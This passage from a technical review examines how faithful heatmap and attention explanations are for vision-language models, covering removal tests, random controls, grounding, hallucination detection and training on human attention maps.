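| | Optimised mask | 0.305 | 0.778 | 0.473 |
| Cambrian | Grad-CAM | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.097 |
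| | Optimised mask | 0.375 | 0.657 | 0.282 |

The optimised mask, Xing and colleagues' own method, scores best on every model and also on the three other datasets they used. But the comparison is circular, because the mask search optimises for necessity and sufficiency, and the deletion and insertion tests measure the same two properties using the same target score. None of the other methods has this advantage.

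A good result still shows that the search worked and that small regions can strongly affect the score, but not that the mask would predict the effect of other changes, such as painting a different number on the bus. Searching with one fill and testing with another would make the comparison fairer. On LLaVA-1.5, IIA comes close to the optimised mask on MMVP without any optimisation.

The ranking of the other three methods depends on the model. On LLaVA-1.5, IIA is far ahead of Grad-CAM, and T-MM is last, on both deletion and insertion scores for all four datasets. On the closely related LLaVA-OneVision, Grad-CAM has the best deletion score of the three and T-MM the best insertion score, again on all four datasets, while IIA does about as well as a random heatmap. IIA's results on LLaVA-1.5 would therefore be a poor reason to choose it for LLaVA-OneVision.

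The negative values for LLaVA-1.5 mean that reversing the heatmaps from Grad-CAM and T-MM would have improved them, if both tests used the same fill. These results may reflect how the methods were set up more than the methods in general. Shen's tests support this, since T-MM's results there depended heavily on which layers it used.

### Hiding an eighth of the image

*AnswerMap* uses a simpler test, with one removal instead of a whole curve. It divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid, greys out the eight cells the heatmap ranks highest, asks Qwen3-VL-4B the question again and counts how many correct answers change. The questions come from TextVQA, which covers text in photos, and GQA, which covers objects and how they relate.

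| Method | TextVQA, answers changed (%) | GQA, answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| T-MM | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| TAM | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Attention from the best layer does slightly better than random cells on TextVQA but worse on GQA, where the regions with the most attention mattered less than randomly chosen cells.

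Occlusion trails AnswerMap by 4.6 points on TextVQA, even though it should have an advantage because it greys out cells on the same grid as the test. This may be because occlusion misses redundant evidence.

The lead almost disappears on other models, however, falling to 0.8 points on the 8-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and 0.4 points on InternVL3.5-8B. On the main test's 400 questions, 0.8 points is about three answers. The results therefore show that AnswerMap does about as well as occlusion with a quarter of the model runs, but they don't establish that its heatmaps are more faithful.

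A changed answer doesn't always mean that the hidden region supported the original answer. A further test removed the whole image to find out which questions Qwen3-VL-4B could answer correctly without it. Hiding AnswerMap's region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image, but also 22.0% of those that didn't. Hiding random cells changed only 2.4% of the answers that didn't need the image. Hiding part of an image can create misleading evidence. For example, the model may guess "14" correctly without the image, but answer "4" when a grey square covers the first digit.

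### Captions, joint removal and X-rays

Gong and colleagues tested seven methods on captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They measured the likelihood of the original caption at three points on each curve, rescaled so that the blank image gives 0 and the original gives 100. These are their results for 1,000 COCO photos:

| Method | 5% deleted | 30% deleted | 30% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 78.3 | 28.0 |
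| Raw attention | 84.4 | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 73.3 | 45.2 |
| Saliency-R1 | 71.0 | 50.3 | 45.2 |

AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation for transformers. The seventh method, CAM, matched Grad-CAM in every column.

How heatmap methods compare depends on how much of the image is removed and on whether the test removes or restores regions. Attention rollout is close to raw attention when 5% of the pixels are removed but far better at 30%. TAM and raw attention score almost the same on deletion, but restoring TAM's top 30% recovers nearly three times as much of the caption's likelihood as restoring raw attention's.

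The table also has no random heatmap for comparison. Hiding Grad-CAM's top 30% lowers the likelihood to 78.3, but hiding a random 30% might lower it just as much, so this result doesn't show that Grad-CAM identified regions that matter to the caption. On a second dataset, OpenPSG, restoring the top 5% gave a negative score for every method, meaning that a few fragments of the photo made the caption less likely than a blank image did. Insertion at that level was probably measuring the effect of an odd-looking input.

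Ky and colleagues remove image patches and question words together. They want to know whether a heatmap finds patches and words that the model combines, and for deletion they compute

synergy = f(both removed) − f(patches removed) − f(words removed) + f(nothing removed)

Suppose the model gives "14" a probability of 0.9. The probability falls to 0.3 without the bus number in the image, 0.4 without the word "number" in the question, and 0.2 without either. The synergy is 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.4. The final score averages the synergy over different amounts of deletion and insertion.

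On three VLMs and three datasets, AttnLRP scored 0.102, attention rollout 0.101, integrated gradients 0.089, Grad-CAM 0.084 and TAM 0.081, compared with 0.073 for a random heatmap. TAM was designed for VLMs but did barely better than the random heatmap.

This measure rewards synergy, which differs from faithfulness. Ky and colleagues designed it because image and text can be redundant, but it handles full redundancy badly. When either the image or the text alone is enough for the answer, removing the right patches and the right words gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Removing irrelevant patches and words gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so a heatmap that highlights irrelevant regions scores higher than one that highlights the right ones. The measure suits questions that require both inputs, and Ky and colleagues chose their datasets with that in mind.

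They also found that the methods' rankings under image removal and under text removal were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. They see this as a failure of the tests. It could also mean that some methods score patches well and words badly.

Removal tests have found almost no signal in heatmaps for medical VLMs. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran insertion and deletion tests on five VLMs that answer questions about chest X-rays. No score differed from that of a random heatmap by more than 0.024. A classifier used as a positive control had an insertion score of 0.690, against 0.666 for a random heatmap. This gap of 0.024 was statistically significant but no larger than the largest gap for the VLMs, so the control is weaker evidence than its significance suggests. A random heatmap can also score high on real images, as the 0.666 shows.

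They then hid each of 256 patches in turn and compared the effects with heatmaps for MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM. The rank correlations were −0.26 for raw attention, −0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.01 for RISE. These heatmaps poorly predict the effect of hiding a single patch. They might do better for larger regions, because one patch covers 0.4% of the X-ray and its neighbours may show the same abnormality.

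### Differences from one photo to the next

All these figures are averages, and a method that does well on average can fail on a particular photo. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*, for the finding that the faithfulness of attention varies by input. In one common pattern, no single attended region is necessary for the answer.

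That pattern has several possible causes, and hiding more of the image helps to separate them. For a photo in which the model attends to two regions, the results might be:

| What the answer depended on | One attended region hidden | Both hidden | Whole image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | Changes if it is the right one | Changes | Changes |
| Either region | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
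| Something outside both regions | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |
| The text alone | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

In the second row, the attention map is a good guide to the evidence, even though it fails a test that hides one region at a time. In the last two rows, the map is misleading. An average over many photos mixes all four cases.

Scores often vary much more between photos than between methods. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, the two best average insertion scores on CLIP's image encoder are 0.397 and 0.384, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.22 across photos. With 5,000 photos, the difference between the averages is probably real, but it is almost no help in predicting which method will do better on the next photo.

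The highest value in a heatmap can help predict whether hiding the selected region will change the answer. When *AnswerMap* sorted TextVQA questions by this value, hiding the region changed 64.2% of answers in the top third and 44.3% in the bottom third. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58.5% and 26.9%. A low maximum is a reason for caution, but even in the top third, more than 35% of answers stayed the same for both models.

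### Which orderings recur

Few pairs of methods appear in more than one of these studies, and some of those change places:

| Pair | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP and Grad-CAM | Gong and colleagues, at 30% removed or restored; Ky and colleagues | None |
| T-MM and Grad-CAM | Xing and colleagues, insertion on LLaVA-OneVision | Xing and colleagues, both scores on LLaVA-1.5 |
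| TAM and attention rollout | *AnswerMap*; Gong and colleagues, 30% restored | Gong and colleagues, 30% deleted; Ky and colleagues |

AttnLRP's lead over Grad-CAM is the most consistent of the three. Methods that measure the effect of altering the image also tend to do well on VLMs, as the optimised masks and occlusion did, but removal tests favour them by design. On CLIP's image encoder, though, occlusion with small 10-pixel squares had the second-worst deletion score of 11 methods. Raw attention is usually near the bottom, but it beat Grad-CAM on deletion in Gong and colleagues' test. Users have no general ranking they can apply to a new model without testing it.

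### Why every removal test needs a random region

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) report that masking the top 30% of patches lowered the accuracy of three VLMs by 8.2 to 11.3 points. They take this as evidence that attention is necessary for extracting features. By itself, the drop doesn't show that these patches mattered more than others, since masking any 30% of an image can cause errors.

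*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) tested a model with a component that selects image regions by attention. Hiding those regions lowered accuracy on V* Bench from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. So about 41 of the 47 points lost depended on which regions were hidden. This suggests that attention can be a good guide to which regions a model needs when the model is trained to select regions with it, despite attention's poor record elsewhere.

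The random region should match the heatmap's region in area, fill and, ideally, shape. Shape matters because a compact block can hide a whole word that the same number of scattered cells may leave legible. Moving the heatmap's region to a random position without changing its shape is therefore a stricter control than picking cells at random.

The randomly chosen cells should be allowed to overlap the highlighted ones in a test of whether the heatmap beats chance, but they should avoid the highlighted cells if the goal is to estimate the damage that hiding alone causes. When a tester picks 8 of 64 cells at random, there is about a 68% chance that at least one is among the heatmap's top eight.

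The same control works for a single photo. A tester can hide the heatmap's region, then hide 19 random regions of the same size and shape, one at a time. If the heatmap's region is no better than a random choice, it has a 1 in 20 chance of lowering the target score more than all 19 others. The test takes 21 model runs, including one on the original photo, fewer than an 8 × 8 occlusion map needs.

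## Can a heatmap show whether an answer is grounded or correct?

A removal test checks whether a heatmap is faithful to the model, but most people use heatmaps to judge the answer. If the bright spot covers the bus number, they conclude that the answer "14" is grounded, meaning that it depends on the relevant evidence in the photo, and that it is probably correct. Either conclusion can be wrong even when the heatmap is faithful.

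### Answers that hardly need the image

Xing and colleagues blurred whole images and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. The table shows how often it fell by less than 30%.

| Model | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.3% | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 16.3% | 4.7% | 13.6% |
| Cambrian | 3.3% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

All three benchmarks are meant to test vision. MMVP has 300 questions about images that CLIP fails to distinguish from one another. For about 76 of these questions, LLaVA-1.5's confidence in its answer was nearly as high when the image was fully blurred. A blurred image can still show rough colours, so these answers may have depended on the image a little.

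A heatmap for such an answer has very little to divide up, but rescaling still gives its top region full brightness.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, studied how much of an image a model needs. Their main benchmark was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in a photo. Randomly dropping 75% of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% on Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5. With no image, every model's accuracy fell to near chance. The models therefore used the photo, but a small part of it was usually enough. The remaining tokens may also have carried information from the dropped patches.

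To test whether the answers depended on the object itself, they edited photos that contained it in three ways. They blacked out the object's exact pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Object's pixels black | Whole box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
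| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The first edit leaves a silhouette that can reveal the object. Replacing the object is a stricter test because the correct answer becomes "no", yet the models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene probably suggested the object, for example when a baseball player makes a glove seem likely.

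The edits did weaken the models' preference for "yes", which Lan and colleagues measured as log p(yes) − log p(no). Suppose this margin is 6 for the original photo and 2 with the glove blacked out. A heatmap of the margin correctly gives the glove a score of 4, but the answer is "yes" either way. A bright glove in the heatmap therefore doesn't mean that the model's answer would change if the glove were missing.

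The same problem arises in medicine. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used 452 X-rays on which radiologists had marked the relevant finding. Hiding the marked region changed 17.0% to 28.1% of the answers from models that used the image. As a control, the study placed a mask of the same size elsewhere. This changed 9.6% to 15.3% of correct answers when the mask was at an anatomically matched position, and 3.0% to 9.8% when it was in the corner farthest from the finding. The ranges aren't fully comparable, because the first also includes wrong answers. But the marked region clearly mattered more than the others, and most answers stayed the same when it was hidden. A heatmap that highlights the region a radiologist marked is therefore weak evidence that the model needed what was in it.

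Sadanandan and Behzadan set two conditions for trusting an attention map of an X-ray: the model must use the image, and its attention must fall on regions that change the answer when hidden. None of the VLMs they tested met both, though three versions of MedGemma and a Qwen3-VL model met the first.

### Right region, wrong answer

Even when an answer does depend on the image, a well-placed heatmap can accompany a mistake. For 100 randomly chosen questions, Xing and colleagues judged whether the answer was right and whether their optimised mask highlighted a region that a person would consider plausible. All four combinations occurred. For the bus, they might arise like this:

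| | Bus number highlighted | Something else highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "14" (right) | The model read the number | The model read "14" on a route sign, or guessed from the scene |
| Answer "41" (wrong) | The model found the number but misread it | The model read a different number |

The models tended to answer questions about the whole scene correctly and with plausible heatmaps, but they often failed on spatial and reasoning questions even when the heatmap highlighted the right region. LLaVA-OneVision had more plausible heatmaps than the other models for most question types, but it was not always more accurate. Cambrian did well at counting, but its heatmaps often highlighted regions that a person would not expect.

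These judgements were subjective, and the sample was small once divided into five question types. A misplaced heatmap can still help explain an error. When asked for the colour of a flower's petals, LLaVA-OneVision answered "yellow", and the heatmap highlighted the flower's central pistil. This suggests that the model gave the pistil's colour instead of the petals', which someone could check by covering the pistil and asking again.

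How much a well-placed bright spot should raise confidence depends on how often wrong answers have one too. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and the heatmap is well placed for 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a well-placed heatmap is right is then

0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.77

Seeing the heatmap raised confidence by only 2 percentage points. If just 20% of wrong answers had well-placed heatmaps, confidence would be 0.92. Anyone who wants to use heatmaps to screen answers needs to measure how often they are well placed for correct answers and for wrong ones, using questions with known answers.

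### Attention on the evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured something similar for attention maps on a larger scale. They used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence, and compared the average attention on image tokens inside and outside the boxes. Early layers attended mostly to the text. Deeper layers attended clearly more to image tokens inside the boxes than outside, even when the model answered incorrectly.

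Liu and colleagues describe this as the model seeing the evidence but not believing it, though attention to the evidence doesn't show that the model could read it. A model might locate the bus number but be unable to tell "14" from "41" because its image tokens are too coarse, which would be a fault in perception.

They also used the attention to improve answers. With about 100 annotated examples, they found the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the boxes. For each new question, they averaged and smoothed the attention from those layers, then used it to highlight part of the image before asking the model. This raised accuracy across several model families without training, so the attention did contain useful information about where the evidence was. *AnswerMap* reports a smaller test with its own heatmaps. When the model also received a close-up of the highlighted region, it corrected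 50% of its 42 wrong answers on 500 TextVQA questions. A random close-up corrected 38%, so much of the benefit came from getting a second, enlarged view.

What a heatmap shows depends on which layer it comes from. *Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) found that attention to the right evidence was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the output, where it could shift to a misleading region. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025) describes a matching change in the predicted words. A correct word can rank highest in the middle layers, but a hallucinated word can gradually overtake it in the later ones. A map from the middle layers would then highlight evidence for the correct word even though the model answered with the hallucinated one.

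Strong attention doesn't distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones either. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that both kinds of object received equally strong visual attention in the middle and late layers. This contradicts the common explanation that models hallucinate objects because they attend too little to the image.

### Sharp attention

Some people judge an attention map by how concentrated it is, on the theory that a confident model looks at one place. Mann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL using two measures. One was the number of separate clusters that remained after keeping only the strongest attention. The other was spatial entropy:

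H = −Σᵢ mᵢ log mᵢ

where mᵢ is patch i's share of the attention. H is 0 if a single patch gets all the attention and log 4, or 1.39, if four patches share it equally.

Over 3,090 cases, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters and −0.012 for entropy, both indistinguishable from zero. Yet masking the most attended patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. These results are compatible because a model may need the bus number both to answer "14" correctly and to misread it as "41". Hiding the number can therefore lower accuracy even if the attention looks the same for right and wrong answers.

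The experiment tested only how sharp the attention maps were, so it didn't test whether they focused on the right region. A map with all its attention on an irrelevant patch of sky has the same entropy as one with all its attention on the bus number. The finding therefore rules out sharp attention as a sign of a reliable answer for these models, but leaves open whether attention on the right region predicts correctness.

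The attention weights contained some information about correctness, but not in a form a person could see. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of one model reached an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using the model's internal vectors at a single layer reached 0.956.

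Agreement among ten answers to the same question was also more informative about correctness than the shape of the model's attention. The share of answers that agreed had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, reports that when all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. Measuring consistency requires no access to the model's internals, but it can't show which part of the image an answer came from.

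### Can a heatmap detect a hallucination?

A gradient measures an effect on the output, so gradient results on hallucination need separate treatment. In an early example, *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) traced the gradients of a hallucinated "12" and found that the image had very little influence. The digit "1" depended mainly on the token just before it. This seemed to support the idea that hallucinated words don't depend on the image, but the example covered only one answer from one model.

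The evidence for heatmaps that sounds strongest, from *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), concerns the saliency of words the model has already written, not of image regions. Zhang and colleagues multiply attention weights by their gradients, much as T-MM does, and report that a model tends to hallucinate when this measure shows its next word depending too little on its previous ones. They interpret this as a failure to remember the context. They found no clear pattern in attention alone.

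The remedy also acts on the text, rejecting candidate words whose saliency is too low and strengthening attention to recent words. It reduced hallucinations in several models. This supports using gradients to detect unreliable words, but it is not evidence that a bright spot on the image means the object is there. The 2023 example also showed the opposite pattern, since the hallucinated digit depended heavily on the preceding token.

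*AnswerMap* provides more direct evidence from image heatmaps. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, including 223 times when the object was absent. The heatmap's highest value was usually lower for these incorrect answers, and it separated them from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.833. Detecting this substantial difference took 16 model runs and no labelled examples.

Hallucinations were rare in this test, though, so warnings based on the heatmap would often be false. An AUC of 0.833 is consistent with a threshold that catches 75% of the hallucinated claims and wrongly flags 25% of the real ones. That threshold would flag about 167 hallucinated claims and 946 real ones, so only 15% of the warnings would be right. The heatmap could still help people choose which answers to check first.

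The useful signal here is the height of the peak, and rescaling each heatmap to its own maximum would erase it. AnswerMap gets its values by asking the model whether the object is present in each strip of the image, so it is partly a consistency check, like asking the same question several times. A good comparison would be the model's probability of "yes" for the full photo, which takes only one run.

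Hiding regions gave a more surprising result. The table shows how often a "yes" changed to "no".

| Claim | Heatmap's region hidden | Random region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| Object absent | 69.5% | 11.2% |

Hallucinated claims depended on the highlighted region more often than true ones did, although *AnswerMap* describes a hallucinated claim as "anchored nowhere". An answer can depend on the image and still be wrong, as when a dog raises the score for "sheep". Hallucinated claims were also easier to change by hiding a random region, perhaps because the model was less sure of them.

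### Looking where people look

A model's answers might seem more trustworthy if it relies on the same image regions as people do. The standard reference for this comparison is VQA-HAT, a set of human attention maps for almost 60,000 image-question pairs that Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) presented in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They showed people a blurred photo, a question and its correct answer, and asked them to sharpen as little of the photo as possible while still letting someone else answer. A second group answered from the sharpened photos with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals. This suggests that the regions marked in the maps are roughly sufficient for a person to answer the question.

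Das and colleagues compared these maps with attention maps from the VQA networks of the time, using rank correlation:

| Map compared with the human map | All questions | Questions without a centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Best VQA attention map | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model that never sees the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | |

The saliency model predicts where people look when they view a photo freely. It beat every VQA network without using the question because its predictions concentrate on the centre of the photo, where the relevant object often is. A plain spot in the centre had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps. The saliency model's advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the human maps that correlated positively with such a spot.

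Most correlations with human maps are hard to interpret without this comparison. Guided backpropagation's 0.292 and GLIMPSE's 0.250 are both lower than a central spot would get on the full set. A bias away from the centre would also lower a method's correlation with centre-heavy human maps, whatever the question, and *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that VLMs' attention consistently favours the border of the image.

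Xing and colleagues compared their optimised masks with the human maps and found correlations of −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision. They don't regard this as a fault, since a model need not use the same evidence as a person. Their masks had good removal scores on these models, so the models may really rely on different evidence than people do. Another possible explanation is that the masks are too small and scattered to match the broad areas that people sharpen.

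### Training a model to match human maps

Researchers have also tried to make models rely on the right regions by training them on human maps. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps for about 6% of a VQA dataset. For each region r, they computed the model's sensitivity

αᵣ = Σᵢ ∂o/∂Pᵣᵢ

where o is the score of the correct answer and Pᵣᵢ are the numbers that describe the region. Whenever two regions are in the wrong order, the training adds a penalty equal to the difference between their values. If people rank the bus above the road but the model's values are 0.2 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.3. The usual loss for answering correctly remains in place alongside these penalties.

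HINT was tested on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. "Tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport?" in training and "volleyball" in testing, so a model that relies on its language prior does badly. HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73%. Applying the same penalty to attention weights left accuracy at 39.37%, although the attention could become more humanlike. A model can learn to attend to the right region without using what is there. In this network, attention had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the effect of hiding each region, compared with 0.48 for gradients.

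HINT also raised the correlation between Grad-CAM heatmaps and human maps from −0.09 to 0.18. In a separate study of captions, crowd workers compared heatmaps from the model before and after this training. They rated the trained model more reasonable in 49.9% of responses and the original in 33.1%. Both heatmaps came with the same correct caption, so the heatmaps alone produced the difference in trust. The training had hardly improved the captions. A standard quality score rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on one test and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on another.

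In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) then showed that the accuracy gain didn't depend on using the right regions. They repeated the training with the human scores reversed, so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and again with random scores. They also tried a penalty that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero.

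| Training | VQA-CP training accuracy | VQA-CP test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9% | 48.2% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| HINT, random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% |
| No regions, all answers penalised | 78.0% | 48.9% |

The differences between the three versions of HINT were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training weakens the model's learned preference for common answers, which helps on VQA-CP because the common answers change between training and test. On VQAv2, where they stay the same, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The original HINT paper reported a small gain on VQAv2, but in that work training also continued on examples without human maps.

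Training with the relevant maps did improve the heatmaps slightly. For 29.76% of correct answers, the most influential region was among the three that people considered most relevant, a higher share than with irrelevant or random maps. But the gain in accuracy had another cause. Without the random control, it would have been natural to attribute that gain to the better heatmaps.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied that supervision can help if it trains more than the heatmap's appearance. Their method also teaches the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when those regions are missing, and to ignore changes elsewhere. It improved accuracy on data similar to the training data and on data with different answer patterns. These extra goals train how the model behaves when its evidence changes, and a heatmap may or may not reflect that behaviour.

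Recent work applies the idea to models that reason in text. Gong and colleagues reward a VLM for the share of its heatmap's total that falls inside a box drawn around the evidence, in addition to rewarding correct answers and the right format. On nine benchmarks, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.5% higher than one trained without the heatmap reward. The heatmap's brightest point fell inside the box for 38.63% of test questions, compared with 32.58% without that reward and 24.49% for the original model.

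The improved pointing is partly expected, because the training rewarded the same kind of heatmap that the test measured. The accuracy gain is better evidence, and training on the heatmap reward alone came within 0.6% of the full method. But the comparison only removes the reward, so it can't show whether the location of the boxes matters. Given the experience with HINT, it also needs a control model rewarded for highlighting random boxes of the same size.

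Rewarding agreement between a model's text and its heatmap can also change the text instead of the heatmap. The method in *Look Where You Say You're Looking* locates the objects mentioned in each step of a model's reasoning and trains its attention to match those regions. This improved results on a suite of 25 benchmarks, and aligning attention with the centre of the image didn't account for the gains. But the model adapted mainly by writing shorter steps that referred to larger regions, which are easier to match. If a model writes "the street" where it used to write "the number on the bus", almost any heatmap will match. Attention to the mentioned regions did increase after controlling for the text, but much of the improved agreement came from the change in wording.
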